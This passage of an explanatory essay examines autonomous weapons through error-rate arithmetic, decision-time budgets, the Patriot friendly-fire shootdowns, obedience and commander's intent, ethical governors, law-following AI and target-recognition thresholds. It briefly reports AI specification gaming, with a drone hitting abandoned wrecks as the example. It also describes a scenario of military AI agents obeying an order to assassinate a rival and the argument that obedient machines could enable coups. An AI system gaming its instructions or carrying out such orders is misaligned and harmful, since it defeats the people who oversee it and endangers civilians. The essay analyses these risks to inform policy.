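Suppose now that a force removes the operator and lets its sentry guns fire on their own. Even a very low error rate can then produce many wrongful engagements, because the guns meet so many people. The expected number is:

machines × days × encounters with non-targets per machine per day × chance of wrongly firing in each encounter

Take ten sentries that operate for 30 days. Each meets 200 civilians a day and wrongly fires in one encounter out of 10,000:

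10 × 30 × 200 × 1/10,000 = 6

In a hypothetical example, a force that uses sentry guns should expect six wrongful engagements in a month. Yet an officer who watched one gun for one day would have only a 2 percent chance of seeing a mistake, and might reasonably conclude that the gun was safe.

The calculation assumes that the error rate is the same everywhere and at all hours, and that the guns are always on, even after the first mistake. It also counts incidents rather than deaths, and one burst could kill several people. The result is an average, so the actual number could be four or nine.

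The number of civilians makes a very large difference. The table below shows the same deployment with only that number changed. The last column also assumes that errors occur independently.

| Civilians met per sentry per day | Total encounters | Expected wrongful engagements | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 60,000 | 6 | 99.8% |
| 20 | 6,000 | 0.6 | 45% |
| 2 | 600 | 0.06 | 6% |
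| 1 every ten days | 30 | 0.003 | 0.3% |

Expected wrongful engagements also rise with the number of machines. A thousand sentries in the busy setting would produce an expected 600 a month. Forces could field that many, since Ukraine is building tens of thousands of ground robots, according to Axe, although many carry supplies rather than guns.

The formula applies equally to human guards, who also make mistakes, so an expected total of six victims does not by itself show that the machines are worse. A rota of soldiers at the same ten posts would meet the same 60,000 civilians. If the soldiers wrongly fired in one encounter out of 5,000, the expected total would be twelve, twice that of the machines.

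The machines differ from human guards in how their errors arise. Suppose a sentry gun mistakes a long pipe on someone's shoulder for a rocket launcher, and one civilian in 10,000 carries such a pipe. This gives the same average error rate as in the earlier example. But if the town repairs its water mains and one civilian in 1,000 carries a pipe, the expected number of wrongful engagements rises from six to 60. A human guard would probably understand why people were carrying pipes after seeing the trench and the first few plumbers. The gun would repeat the mistake at any hour, and so would the other nine, because they run the same software. Endurance makes this worse because a machine that lacks understanding has more chances to repeat the same error when it operates without stopping.

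Testing is unlikely to rule this out beforehand, because rare errors take very long tests to exclude, as with the strike drone's wrong attacks. To show that the error rate is below one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 encounters without a mistake. The ten sentries would have that many encounters in 15 days. That error rate would still be far too high for the busy setting. To reduce the chance of any wrongful engagement during the month to about 5 percent, the force would need a rate below one in 1.2 million, and proving it would take roughly 3.6 million test encounters without a mistake.

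### Where endurance is enough

Endurance can provide most of the capability a system needs where civilians are rare and targets are distinctive. The fenced strip around a remote air base comes close to meeting these conditions, and so does a search for the radar signals that Harpy homes in on, provided there are no civilian radars in the area. In such cases the sensors need to detect that something is there, and people can decide in advance what its presence means.

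Some lawyers cited by Boulanin and Verbruggen apply a similar test to sentry guns, arguing that a fully autonomous mode could be lawful where a force can reasonably assume that no civilians are present and the circumstances make the use of force proportionate. Others think it would always be unlawful, because the gun can neither tell civilians from soldiers nor weigh proportionality. The expected number of errors supports the first group's view only if there are in fact no civilians present for as long as the guns are on.

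Endurance alone is not enough for a sentry at a checkpoint, in a farming village or on a road that refugees use. Most of the people it meets there are not targets, and they often differ from the enemy in behaviour or context rather than in shape or heat. Explaining Ukrainian opposition to robots that decide to kill, the defence analyst Olena Kryzhanivska told Washington Technology that Ukrainian forces still operate in areas where children and elderly people live.

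A setting can also change during a long deployment. Suppose the ten sentries start the month in a nearly deserted village, where each meets two civilians a day, but the residents return after 15 days and each sentry then meets 200 a day. The commander who approved the deployment expected 0.06 wrongful engagements, but the expected number would now be about three, nearly all in the second half of the month. A longer deployment makes such a change more likely, which is one argument for legal limits on how long an autonomous weapon may operate.

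## Speed and the time available to decide

Speed is the second virtue Gordon Johnson names, and it sometimes determines whether a person can take part in a decision. A time budget can help show when it does, by comparing the time between detecting a threat and its arrival with the time the equipment needs to respond.

A warship's radar cannot detect a missile skimming the waves until the missile crosses the radar horizon. If the antenna is 16 metres above the water and the missile 4 metres, the standard formula gives a radar horizon of 4.12 × (√16 + √4), or about 25 kilometres. A missile flying at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in 83 seconds, and one flying at 900 metres per second covers it in 28 seconds.

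The crew can't spend all of that time deciding. Suppose they want to destroy the missile while it is still 10 kilometres away, with an interceptor that averages 900 metres per second. Suppose also that this hypothetical ship is as quick as Rapier, a British air defence system that takes six seconds from detection to launch, according to Boulanin and Verbruggen.

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
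|---|---|---|
| From detection to impact | 83 s | 28 s |
| From detection until the missile is 10 km away | 50 s | 17 s |
| Less the interceptor's flight | 11 s | 11 s |
| Less the system's own reaction time | 6 s | 6 s |
| Left for a human decision | 33 s | none |

The crew could let the fast missile come within 5 kilometres, which would give them about 11 seconds to decide but almost no chance of a second shot. If six slow missiles arrive together and an officer approves each interception in turn, the officer has five or six seconds for each instead of 33.

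A navy can regain some of this time by putting a radar on an aircraft. At 9,000 metres, the radar has a horizon of about 400 kilometres, which would give 22 minutes' warning of the slower missile, provided that the radar can pick out a small object against the waves.

A rocket travelling at 300 metres per second reaches a tank 100 metres away in a third of a second. People need about a fifth of a second just to press a button when an expected light comes on, so no tank crew could recognise the rocket and choose a response in time.

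### Rules set before the attack

The Phalanx gun deals with the short time available by applying rules that people wrote beforehand. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, its software checks whether an object is getting closer, whether it is predicted to hit the ship, and whether its speed lies between two limits that the crew can adjust.

These checks work without identifying the object, because very few harmless things fly straight at a warship at the speed of a missile. Crews of air defence systems also generally load the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft to mark out where it is safe to fire. The ship's gun can also fire at fast attack boats, while a land version engages only incoming projectiles, apparently because the risk of hitting the wrong thing is higher on land.

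Active protection systems do a similar job for armoured vehicles. Sensors detect a rocket or missile, software estimates its speed and path, and the system fires a small rocket or a shotgun-like blast at it. Boulanin and Verbruggen identified 17 models, all designed to complete this sequence without human approval. Reaction time largely determines how much protection they give. A system that needs 300 milliseconds to react can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the enemy launched it from at least 400 metres away, while one that needs half a millisecond can stop a missile launched from within 10 metres.

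The crew of an armored vehicle cannot switch off its active protection system in the middle of an attack, so they must decide beforehand whether to leave it on when infantry or civilians are nearby. The blast that stops a rocket can also kill people. Israel's Trophy system reportedly harmed no civilians in Gaza in 2014, but armies had used such systems in few wars by then.

In these cases a fast, narrow system is good enough, and general intelligence would add little in a third of a second. Engineers can describe the threat by its motion, and the right response is nearly always the same.

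### How Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft

Patriot, the US Army's long-range air defence system, has a harder task because friendly aircraft share its airspace. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each launch. In automatic mode, Patriot fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, reports in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that one of the contractor's engineers told him the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles. Safeguard was designed to intercept missiles at the edge of space, where there is little else it could hit by mistake.

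In the 1991 Gulf War, computers at first directed Patriot's fire without soldiers taking part in the decision, according to the Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets*. Units switched to a manual mode after a series of false targets. Even so, Hawley writes, the Army came out of the war with too much trust in automatic operation.

On 22 March 2003, two days into the Iraq War, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), Patriot's software classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, as it began its descent. Programmers had based the criteria for such missiles on many types from around the world, which made them broad enough to fit a descending aircraft.

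The battery then sent the jet an automatic radio query, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), and got no reply. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's encrypted IFF had failed, most likely because of a power fault that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted check. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew knew little about what else was flying.

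The software had classified a Tornado jet as a missile, and the air defence crew's screen showed it coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide, and they launched, killing both men in the jet. The crew had followed the rules of engagement and their training, which taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet when it changed course.

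The Tornado's speed may have been another clue that it was not a missile. In The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004), Theodore Postol, an MIT professor and longtime critic of Patriot, says the only anti-radiation missile in the area flew at about twice the speed of sound, so with a minute to go it would have been roughly 25 miles away. The Tornado was less than half as fast and was probably 10 to 15 miles away. These distances are estimates that assume the crew fired almost at once, but if they are roughly right, the crew should have been able to tell the two apart by speed alone.

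In the Tornado's case, people made the final decision, and they had about twice as long to make it as the officers on the imaginary ship. But they lacked independent information and had little reason to doubt what the screen showed.

The second shootdown followed an attempt to add a safeguard. Commanders wanted another look at each target before any launch, so they left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. Hawley explains what went wrong on 2 April:

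1. Electromagnetic interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist.
2. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare.
3. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired.
4. The interceptor switched on its own seeker near the end of its flight. There was no ballistic missile to find, so it homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

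The official account differs from Hawley's on whether anyone meant to fire. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that crews at two batteries and a command centre each mistook the jet for a missile. Their agreement made them more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch. Hawley explains more of the mechanism, but wrote almost 14 years later. If the official version is right, the crews treated two matching reports as strong confirmation, although both came from Patriot batteries that could make the same mistake.

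Patriot did its assigned job of stopping ballistic missiles in that war. The Defense Science Board (2005) found that it engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and destroyed at least eight. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period. If Patriot had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms and nine real ones, so nearly a third would have been wrong. The board thought the largely automatic procedure suited heavy missile attacks but not airspace crowded with friendly aircraft, and it recommended more operator control.

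After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask for it. He still supports highly automated operation against large missile salvos, which could overwhelm human operators.

### Human errors under time pressure

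People in a hurry also shoot down the wrong aircraft, sometimes when the machine's data are correct. In 1988 the Aegis combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly showed an aircraft that was climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency. Boulanin and Verbruggen recount that the crew, under stress and expecting an attack, took it for a combat aircraft diving at them. The crew shot down the aircraft, Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board.

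In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed a second, after Houthi forces in Yemen had fired drones and a missile. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes a quick series of mistakes after a long period of rushed training and equipment failures. Task & Purpose reports that investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". In March 2026 Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es during Iranian air attacks. Israel National News' *American F-15s were shot down due to mistaken identification* cites a Wall Street Journal report that a Kuwaiti fighter fired the missiles.

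These cases weaken the idea that a person in the loop is enough to prevent such errors. They don't show that automation would have done better, since software would also have to distinguish a returning jet from an incoming missile. Better training and shared information about where friendly aircraft are would help both people and machines.

### DARPA's dogfights

In close air combat, speed helps in attack as well as defence. In August 2020 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials, in which eight teams entered AI pilots for simulated F-16s. The program from Heron Systems, a small American company, beat the other entries and then defeated an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0.

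The conditions favoured the program. It had exact information about its opponent's position, which real sensors would not provide. Each fight was one against one, with guns only. The program also used head-on gun attacks effectively, which Air Force training rules forbid because of the danger of collision. The human pilot wore a virtual reality headset and could not feel the aircraft move.

DARPA and the Air Force then moved to a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16. AI programs began flying it in December 2022, and across 21 flights engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of its flight-critical software. In September 2023 the X-62A flew mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, at times within 2,000 feet. Safety pilots were on board but did not have to take over. The flights showed that the software could fly such a fight safely, but DARPA didn't publish a score, so they didn't show that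 it would win.

Later work has addressed more realistic combat. DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements program deals with several aircraft fighting beyond visual range, where each side has only partial information about the other. Helsing's Centaur flights in the Gripen also involved long-range combat. Shield AI, which bought Heron in 2021, now supplies mission software for the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft.

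None of these trials required the program to decide whether the other aircraft was an enemy or whether the rules allowed an attack. A person can often make those decisions before the close fight begins and then leave the flying to the program. The need for very fast manoeuvring is therefore a weak argument for letting the program choose its targets.

### The 2026 targeting doctrine

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine, the guide to how American forces decide what to attack. The text is not public, but Bloomberg reviewed it and NDTV carried the report. A new chapter on the future says that the speed of warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also predicts a shift from systems in which a person starts an action to systems in which AI starts it and people monitor.

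The document also warns that relying on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, and it calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply any. It cautions against depending too heavily on AI output without human oversight and keeps commanders responsible for following the law of war. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The official's statement describes current practice, while the disputed sentence is a forecast, so both can be true.

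Speed is a strong argument for autonomy in some parts of targeting and a weak one in others. A crew defending its ship against an incoming missile can't choose how long to take, and may lose the ship if it responds too slowly. Most targeting has no such deadline. A bridge will still be there if a commander takes another five minutes to decide whether to bomb it. In these cases, a force chooses to act quickly because it hopes to gain an advantage.

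A mobile missile launcher falls in between. Suppose it needs ten minutes to stop, fire and drive away. A force that takes 12 minutes to strike will always be late, but one that takes eight can hit it. Cutting the time further, to three minutes, adds only a margin of safety, at least until the enemy learns to leave sooner.

Much of the time AI saves comes from preparing decisions, which a person can still make. In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) report that with Maven, a system that brings targeting data together, the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps needed only 20 people for work that took 2,000 in 2003. They also quote Admiral Brad Cooper as saying that AI can do in seconds work that once took hours or days, and that humans will always make the final decision to shoot.

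But faster preparation puts more pressure on that final decision. If a strike takes six hours to prepare and five minutes to approve, removing the approval would save about 1 percent of the total time. If AI cuts the preparation to one minute, the same five minutes become 83 percent of the total, and the commander looks like the bottleneck. The enemy has done nothing to cause this, and the commander needs the five minutes as much as before.

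Supporters of more autonomy reply that slower forces lose. Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare* warns of entering "a machine-speed fight with a dial-up mindset" while China's military integrates AI into its targeting and command. Scale AI sells AI to the military and would benefit if the Pentagon agreed. The argument is still persuasive where machines on both sides act directly against each other, as in a missile salvo or a fight between drone swarms, but much less so for the bridge.

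### Accidental escalation

In "When Speed Kills", a 2019 article in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz examined how fast autonomous weapons might affect relations between rival states. If leaders expect to lose a war very quickly, they have more reason to strike first in a crisis. States also have difficulty judging how good a rival's software is, because they can't count it by satellite as they can missile silos. Each side may therefore assume the worst and build more weapons.

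Paul Scharre, who worked on the Pentagon's early policy for autonomous weapons, worries about how these weapons might interact with each other. In the 2018 book *Army of None*, Scharre compares the danger to the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, partly because trading programs reacted to one another. An automatic five-second pause in one futures market helped stop the fall, but two hostile armies have no equivalent of an exchange that could pause the fighting.

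Faster automated responses leave people less time to interrupt escalating violence, but the rules for firing back determine whether it escalates. In a simple model, rival border systems fire back automatically, and each attack provokes two in return. One mistaken shot then leads to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, attacks in the tenth round. If each round takes half a second, this happens in five seconds. If each round requires ten minutes of human deliberation, it takes 100 minutes, which leaves time to telephone the other side. But if each attack provokes an average of only half an attack in return, the fighting dies out at either speed.

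According to Lewis, misunderstandings are common in military operations, but people usually correct them as they keep talking. Autonomous systems that act quickly or out of contact may leave no time for this, which raises the risk of unintended escalation between states.

There is no well-documented case of autonomous weapons starting a war in this way, so the worry rests on models and comparisons with other fields. Experiments in which language models escalate in war games test the models' judgment, not their speed. Generals also have good reasons to avoid weapons that might start a war without orders. But each side can test only its own system beforehand, and the danger comes from how the two systems interact.

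Defensive systems that destroy only incoming munitions carry much less of this risk. When Phalanx shoots down a missile, nobody on the other side dies, and their systems have no new attack to respond to. Firing back at the launcher is riskier. Boulanin and Verbruggen note that Trophy can calculate where a shot came from as well as stop it. Trophy has to stop a rocket in a fraction of a second, but the crew can usually take longer to decide whether to fire on the launch site, where there may be civilians as well as the person who launched it.

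## Obedience, commander's intent and refusal

Obedience, the last of Gordon Johnson's three virtues, covers three separate abilities: carrying out an order, staying within limits that people have set, and stopping when told to. Many weapons have one of these abilities without the others. A landmine stays where soldiers put it, but nobody can order it to stop. In Hawley's account of the second Patriot shootdown, a launcher carried out an order to get ready but then went on to fire.

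### Building obedience into a weapon

A drone's crew gives it orders mostly by loading data, such as a route, a set of coordinates or a list of target types. The drone doesn't need a radio link after launch to carry out these orders, but the commander needs one to change them in flight. If the enemy jams the link, the drone may carry out an order that its commander has already withdrawn. If the enemy captures the link, for instance by stealing the encryption keys, the drone may carry out the enemy's orders instead.

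Software enforces a drone's limits by checking its position against a boundary on a map, the time against a deadline, and each possible target against a no-strike list of places such as hospitals. These checks run on board, so they still work if the drone's communications are jammed, but they depend on knowing the drone's true position. An enemy who broadcasts false satellite navigation signals might shift the drone's calculated position by three kilometres. The drone could then attack a town outside its boundary while its checks showed that it was inside. Designers can add a second method of navigation, such as motion sensors, and have the drone end its mission if the two disagree.

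An abort signal can stop a weapon only if the communications link is working. In September 2009, a US Air Force Reaper drone over Afghanistan stopped responding to its crew and headed for the border, so an American fighter shot it down.

A weapon can deactivate itself without receiving a signal. A mine with a battery-powered fuse, for example, stops working when the battery runs out. A Hague treaty of 1907 banned floating contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lost control of them. In 1996 states agreed that, of the anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery, at most 10 percent may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days and at most one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days.

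Designers also have to decide what a drone does when it loses contact with its operator. An enemy with a jammer can block the abort signal if the drone is designed to carry on, or stop a whole attack if drones are designed to turn back. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons sets a compromise for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles. When they lose contact, they may still engage targets an operator has already selected, but they may not select new ones.

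### Why armies do not want literal obedience

Following every rule to the letter can slow a company down, and workers sometimes do it deliberately instead of going on strike. An army whose soldiers did this would soon be in trouble, because orders go out of date quickly and nobody can write one that covers everything. Most Western armies therefore teach *mission command*, in which superiors explain what they want to achieve and why, and leave subordinates to work out how.

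*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad et al., 2026) traces this idea back about 150 years to the Prussian army. Its central element is the *commander's intent*, a short statement of an operation's purpose, method and desired end state. When events change, subordinates should act on their own judgment as long as they still serve that intent. Australian doctrine makes such initiative a duty, so a lieutenant who lets an opportunity pass because the order did not mention it has failed in that duty.

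Software often satisfies its instructions technically but violates the intention behind them. AI researchers call this *specification gaming*, as Grey and Segerie explain in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). For example, a drone trained to hit as many vehicles as possible might attack abandoned wrecks because they are easy to hit.

Hepworth and colleagues also reproduce an assessment of which principles of mission command could apply to machines. In that assessment, competence and the acceptance of risk could apply, but mutual trust could not because it has to run in both directions. The answer for shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative was "Yes and No", depending on the context. These four principles are most of what separates mission command from ordinary orders, so the mixed answer is less encouraging than it sounds.

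### A convoy beside a hospital

Suppose a brigade commander sends a drone to destroy six ammunition trucks on a road to a bridge. Enemy guns across the river are shelling the brigade and have nearly run out of shells, so the commander wants to stop the trucks before they cross. The drone is authorised to attack military trucks on a 20-kilometre stretch of the road between 1 pm and 2 pm. At 1.20 pm it finds the trucks beside a hospital, 12 kilometres short of the bridge.

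If the drone follows its order literally, it attacks at once. The trucks match the target list, they are on the right stretch of road, and the hour has not run out. A no-strike list would prevent the attack if it included the hospital. But if doctors opened the hospital in a school yesterday, it probably isn't on the list, and the strike would then be within every limit. An operator watching the video might notice ambulances and send the abort signal, if the link works.

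An officer who knew the purpose of the order would probably see that there is no need to attack yet. At 40 kilometres an hour, the trucks will take 18 minutes to reach the bridge, so the drone can wait and hit them on the open road. To reach the same conclusion, a machine must know why the trucks matter, recognise that the school is being used as a hospital, and predict where the trucks will go next.

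Knowing the purpose also makes it possible to choose methods that the commander would hate. Destroying the bridge would keep the shells from the guns too, but the brigade may need that bridge for its own advance tomorrow. A human officer would know this, or would at least think to ask.

Serving the commander's intent does not always mean holding back. If the drone is low on fuel, waiting may let the shells through, so a machine that pursues only the commander's purpose has a reason to attack immediately. The patients' protection comes from the law, and whether a machine could apply the law is a further problem.

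It is harder to say what a machine should do when it can't reach its commander. In a fictional story by Hepworth and colleagues, an uncrewed vehicle is taking a wounded soldier to a field hospital. The commander wants the vehicle to stay concealed, and to report with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5 percent to the journey. A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7 percent. The vehicle sends a message, which doesn't get through, and takes the detour anyway. The commander approves it afterwards.

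Hepworth and colleagues present this as mission command working properly, and for an ambulance it probably is. The same design would be dangerous in an armed vehicle, because the vehicle would gain authority when it lost contact, and an enemy could loosen its limits by jamming its communications. The rule in the 2012 directive seems better for weapons, because losing the link gives them no new authority to choose targets.

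### Orders that soldiers must refuse

Soldiers must refuse clearly unlawful orders, and those who obey them usually can't escape punishment by saying that a superior gave the order. At My Lai in 1968, American soldiers killed several hundred unarmed Vietnamese villagers. Lieutenant William Calley argued that he had followed orders, but a court-martial convicted him of murder.

The threshold for refusing an order is deliberately high. Soldiers should presume that an order is lawful unless it is obviously illegal, because an army could hardly function if every private reviewed every order. An order to shoot prisoners is obviously illegal. The order to destroy the ammunition trucks was lawful when the commander gave it, and became doubtful only because of where the trucks stopped. That case falls under a separate duty to call off or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the harm to civilians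 would be excessive.

A machine that did both jobs would have to recognise orders that were wrong from the start and lawful orders that had become wrong since they were given. Engineers and lawyers have proposed two different ways to build such a machine.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, wanted to add a separate program that could veto an attack. Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009), in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, describe a prototype. The governor sits between the software that plans an attack and the weapon that would carry it out. Applied to the convoy, it would work roughly like this:

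1. **Inputs.** The planning software proposes to strike the trucks. The governor intercepts the command and takes in the available evidence, such as what the sensors have detected, where the drone is and what the mission permits.
2. **Constraint check.** It tests the proposed strike against constraints drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. Programmers write each constraint in formal logic, so that "no attacks within 200 metres of a hospital" becomes a statement the program can test. The governor also checks whether the attack would be proportionate.
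3. **Veto.** If the strike breaks a constraint, the governor blocks it. It notifies the planning software, which can look for another plan, and warns the operator about the constraint at stake.

If the drone's data mark the school as a hospital, the governor blocks the strike, and the planning software can propose waiting for the open road. If the data show only a school-sized building, they do not trigger the same constraint, and the attack goes ahead. The reasoning is correct in both cases, so the outcome depends on the evidence and on what the programmers thought to include.

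*Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (Schneier, 2008) quotes an earlier report in which Arkin called the project's first steps "very preliminary and subject to major revision". Arkin later told the science writer Paul Hyman that the design would also send a message to military lawyers for review after the action, which might discourage soldiers from making illegal attacks. He did not know whether the Pentagon planned to use the design.

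### Law-following AI

Programmers must write the governor's rules in advance, but large language models can read the law itself. Starting from this ability, *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should build AI agents that work out what the law requires and refuse to break it, even when the people they work for tell them to. It argues that the case is strongest for agents that exercise government power, and favours requiring officials to show that such an agent follows the law before they deploy it.

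O'Keefe and colleagues fear the "AI henchman", a loyal agent that obeys the law only when breaking it would cause trouble for its boss. In one of their scenarios, set in 2032, a president orders a team of military AI agents to assassinate an election rival. The agents hack the rival's self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. A soldier would have a duty to disobey that order, and O'Keefe and colleagues want AI agents to refuse it too.

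The law-following AI proposal would impose legal duties on AI agents without making them legal persons. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) identifies this as the proposal's central innovation. The proposal leaves much open, including which laws an agent must follow and how much legal risk it may take. More than forty scholars met in August 2025 to work on the idea, but the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises their discussions without trying to present a consensus.

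O'Keefe and colleagues cite a benchmark on which GPT-4, released in 2023, applied legal rules to facts correctly 82 percent of the time, though models recalled the rules correctly only 59 percent of the time. Models have improved greatly since then, so legal knowledge may not be the main obstacle for much longer. But a drone that knew the law on hospitals perfectly would still need to find out that a school had become a hospital. O'Keefe and colleagues write mainly about agents that work through computers, which often have the relevant documents in front of them, whereas a drone over a battlefield has a camera and a communications link that may be broken.

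### Refusal as a check on rulers

Refusal also matters in politics, because anyone who wants to seize power needs people to help. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to take over the government, but members of the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days.

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that obedient machines could remove this restraint. Anyone who plans a coup today has to persuade soldiers to cooperate, and in mature democracies most soldiers are loyal to the country's institutions. If autonomous weapons that obey one person replace enough of those soldiers, that person no longer needs the soldiers' cooperation. The plotter would not need to control the whole army, since some coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene.

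The argument concerns AI far more capable than today's, including robots that can fully replace soldiers. The Ukrainian robot that held a crossroads would be a poor tool for a coup, because its operators, technicians and drone pilots could all refuse. But leaders have an interest in loyal machines, and a war would give them an excuse to deploy such machines quickly.

Copies of the same software add to the danger. If a president needs ten battalions and each commander independently has an 80 percent chance of obeying, all ten will obey only about 11 percent of the time (0.8¹⁰). Ten robot battalions running the same program would probably all obey or all refuse the same order, so the chance that all ten obey stays near 80 percent. The 11 percent figure is too low because real officers influence one another, but they still differ more than copies of a program do. Forethought recommends that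 militaries buy AI from several independent suppliers, mainly as a defence against hidden loyalties, but this would also reduce the risk from identical copies.

One reply is that soldiers are not much of a safeguard against criminal orders. Many of Calley's men took part in the killing at My Lai. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead troops against protesters in Beijing, but other officers took over, and the army killed at least several hundred people. Soldiers also commit crimes out of fear or revenge, which machines would not feel. This is a good argument for machines when the crime would violate orders, but a bad one when the order itself is criminal, because a machine that reliably obeys then makes things worse.

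Commanders have a different objection, that a machine which may refuse orders is harder to command. They can't plan an attack if they don't know which weapons will take part, and an enemy who learns what triggers a refusal will park more of its trucks beside hospitals. False alarms are also a problem. Suppose a force gives 10,000 attack orders, of which ten are clearly unlawful. A machine that refuses nine of those ten, but also wrongly refuses 1 percent of the lawful orders, will refuse about 109 times. Only nine of those refusals, or about one in twelve, will be justified. Officers would soon get used to overriding the machine, and might then override a justified refusal.

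This objection is weaker in the case of a coup. Orders to surround parliament are rare, and a force can accept some delay while several people confirm one. Forethought suggests requiring approval from several officers to use large groups of autonomous weapons, and fitting the weapons with a remote off-switch that does not depend on a neural network's judgment. Both measures leave the decision to refuse with people, which makes them easier to build than a machine that understands constitutional law. However, the off-switch offers no protection if the plotters control it.

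Machines that judge orders for themselves would need to handle much harder cases. In a constitutional crisis, courts and the president may disagree about what is legal, and each may give the same weapons opposite orders. A ruler may also change the law before giving an order, and a machine that follows only the law would then obey an order that a conscientious soldier might refuse.

Johnson was right that robots don't forget their orders, but literal obedience requires little more than memory, a map and a clock. To serve a commander's intent, a machine must also identify what the commander is trying to achieve and which methods would be unacceptable. To obey the law, it must determine what is inside a target building and, in the worst case, whether the person giving the orders still has the right to give them. Following instructions can therefore replace general intelligence only when the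 instructions will remain sound until the weapon completes its task.

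## Target recognition without understanding

A weapon that can't tell a tank from a tractor is of little use, even if it is fast, has long endurance and follows commands reliably. Harpy avoids most of this difficulty because it targets working radars, which emit signals that engineers can describe beforehand. Nobody can write an equally simple description of a tank on video, since the same tank looks different from above, in snow or under a net. Developers instead train software on thousands of labelled pictures. The software uses them to derive a *target profile*, the sensor characteristics that the weapon will treat as indicating a target.

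### From a picture to a score

CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) divides automatic target recognition into three steps: detecting an object, classifying it and tracking it. The think-tank paper is based on dozens of interviews with manufacturers and Ukrainian officials.

A video frame reaches the computer as a grid of numbers for brightness and colour. A neural network, a program with internal settings tuned on training examples, passes the grid through many layers of filters. Early filters typically respond to edges and corners, and later ones to combinations such as a row of wheels. The network marks the parts of the frame that may contain an object and calculates a raw score for each class on its list.

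Suppose one object scores 4 for "tank", 2 for "truck" and 1 for "tractor". A common formula called softmax turns these scores into shares of 100 percent. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the share for "tank" is:

e⁴ ÷ (e⁴ + e² + e¹) ≈ 54.6 ÷ 64.7 ≈ 0.84

The software reports a tank with 84 percent confidence, then looks for the same object in the next frame to track it.

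The 84 percent measures how well the object matches "tank" relative to the other classes on the list, so it may not be the probability that the object is a tank. Even with a combine harvester, the classifier would divide the score among tank, truck and tractor, unless the developers had added a class for everything else. Testers can check whether objects that score 84 percent are tanks 84 percent of the time, but the result holds only for pictures like the ones they used.

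### Thresholds and false alarms

Someone then has to choose a threshold, the score above which the software flags an object as a target. A low threshold misses few targets but flags many harmless objects, and a high one does the opposite.

Suppose a drone's camera passes over 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are targets. At a moderate threshold, the detector finds 95 percent of the targets and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other vehicles. It flags 19 targets and about 20 of the 980 other vehicles. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise that the detector classifies 98 percent of vehicles correctly, even though about half of the vehicles it flags are not targets.

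The table compares this with two other thresholds, using invented but plausible rates.

| Threshold | Targets found | Others wrongly flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 10% | 20 | 98 | 17% |
| Middle | 95% | 2% | 19 | 20 | 49% |
| High | 80% | 0.2% | 16 | 2 | 89% |

The best threshold depends on what happens after the software flags a vehicle. If an analyst checks every flagged vehicle, the low threshold works quite well, because it leaves about 118 vehicles to examine instead of 1,000. If the weapon attacks whatever the software flags, even the high threshold leads to about two wrong attacks and lets four targets escape.

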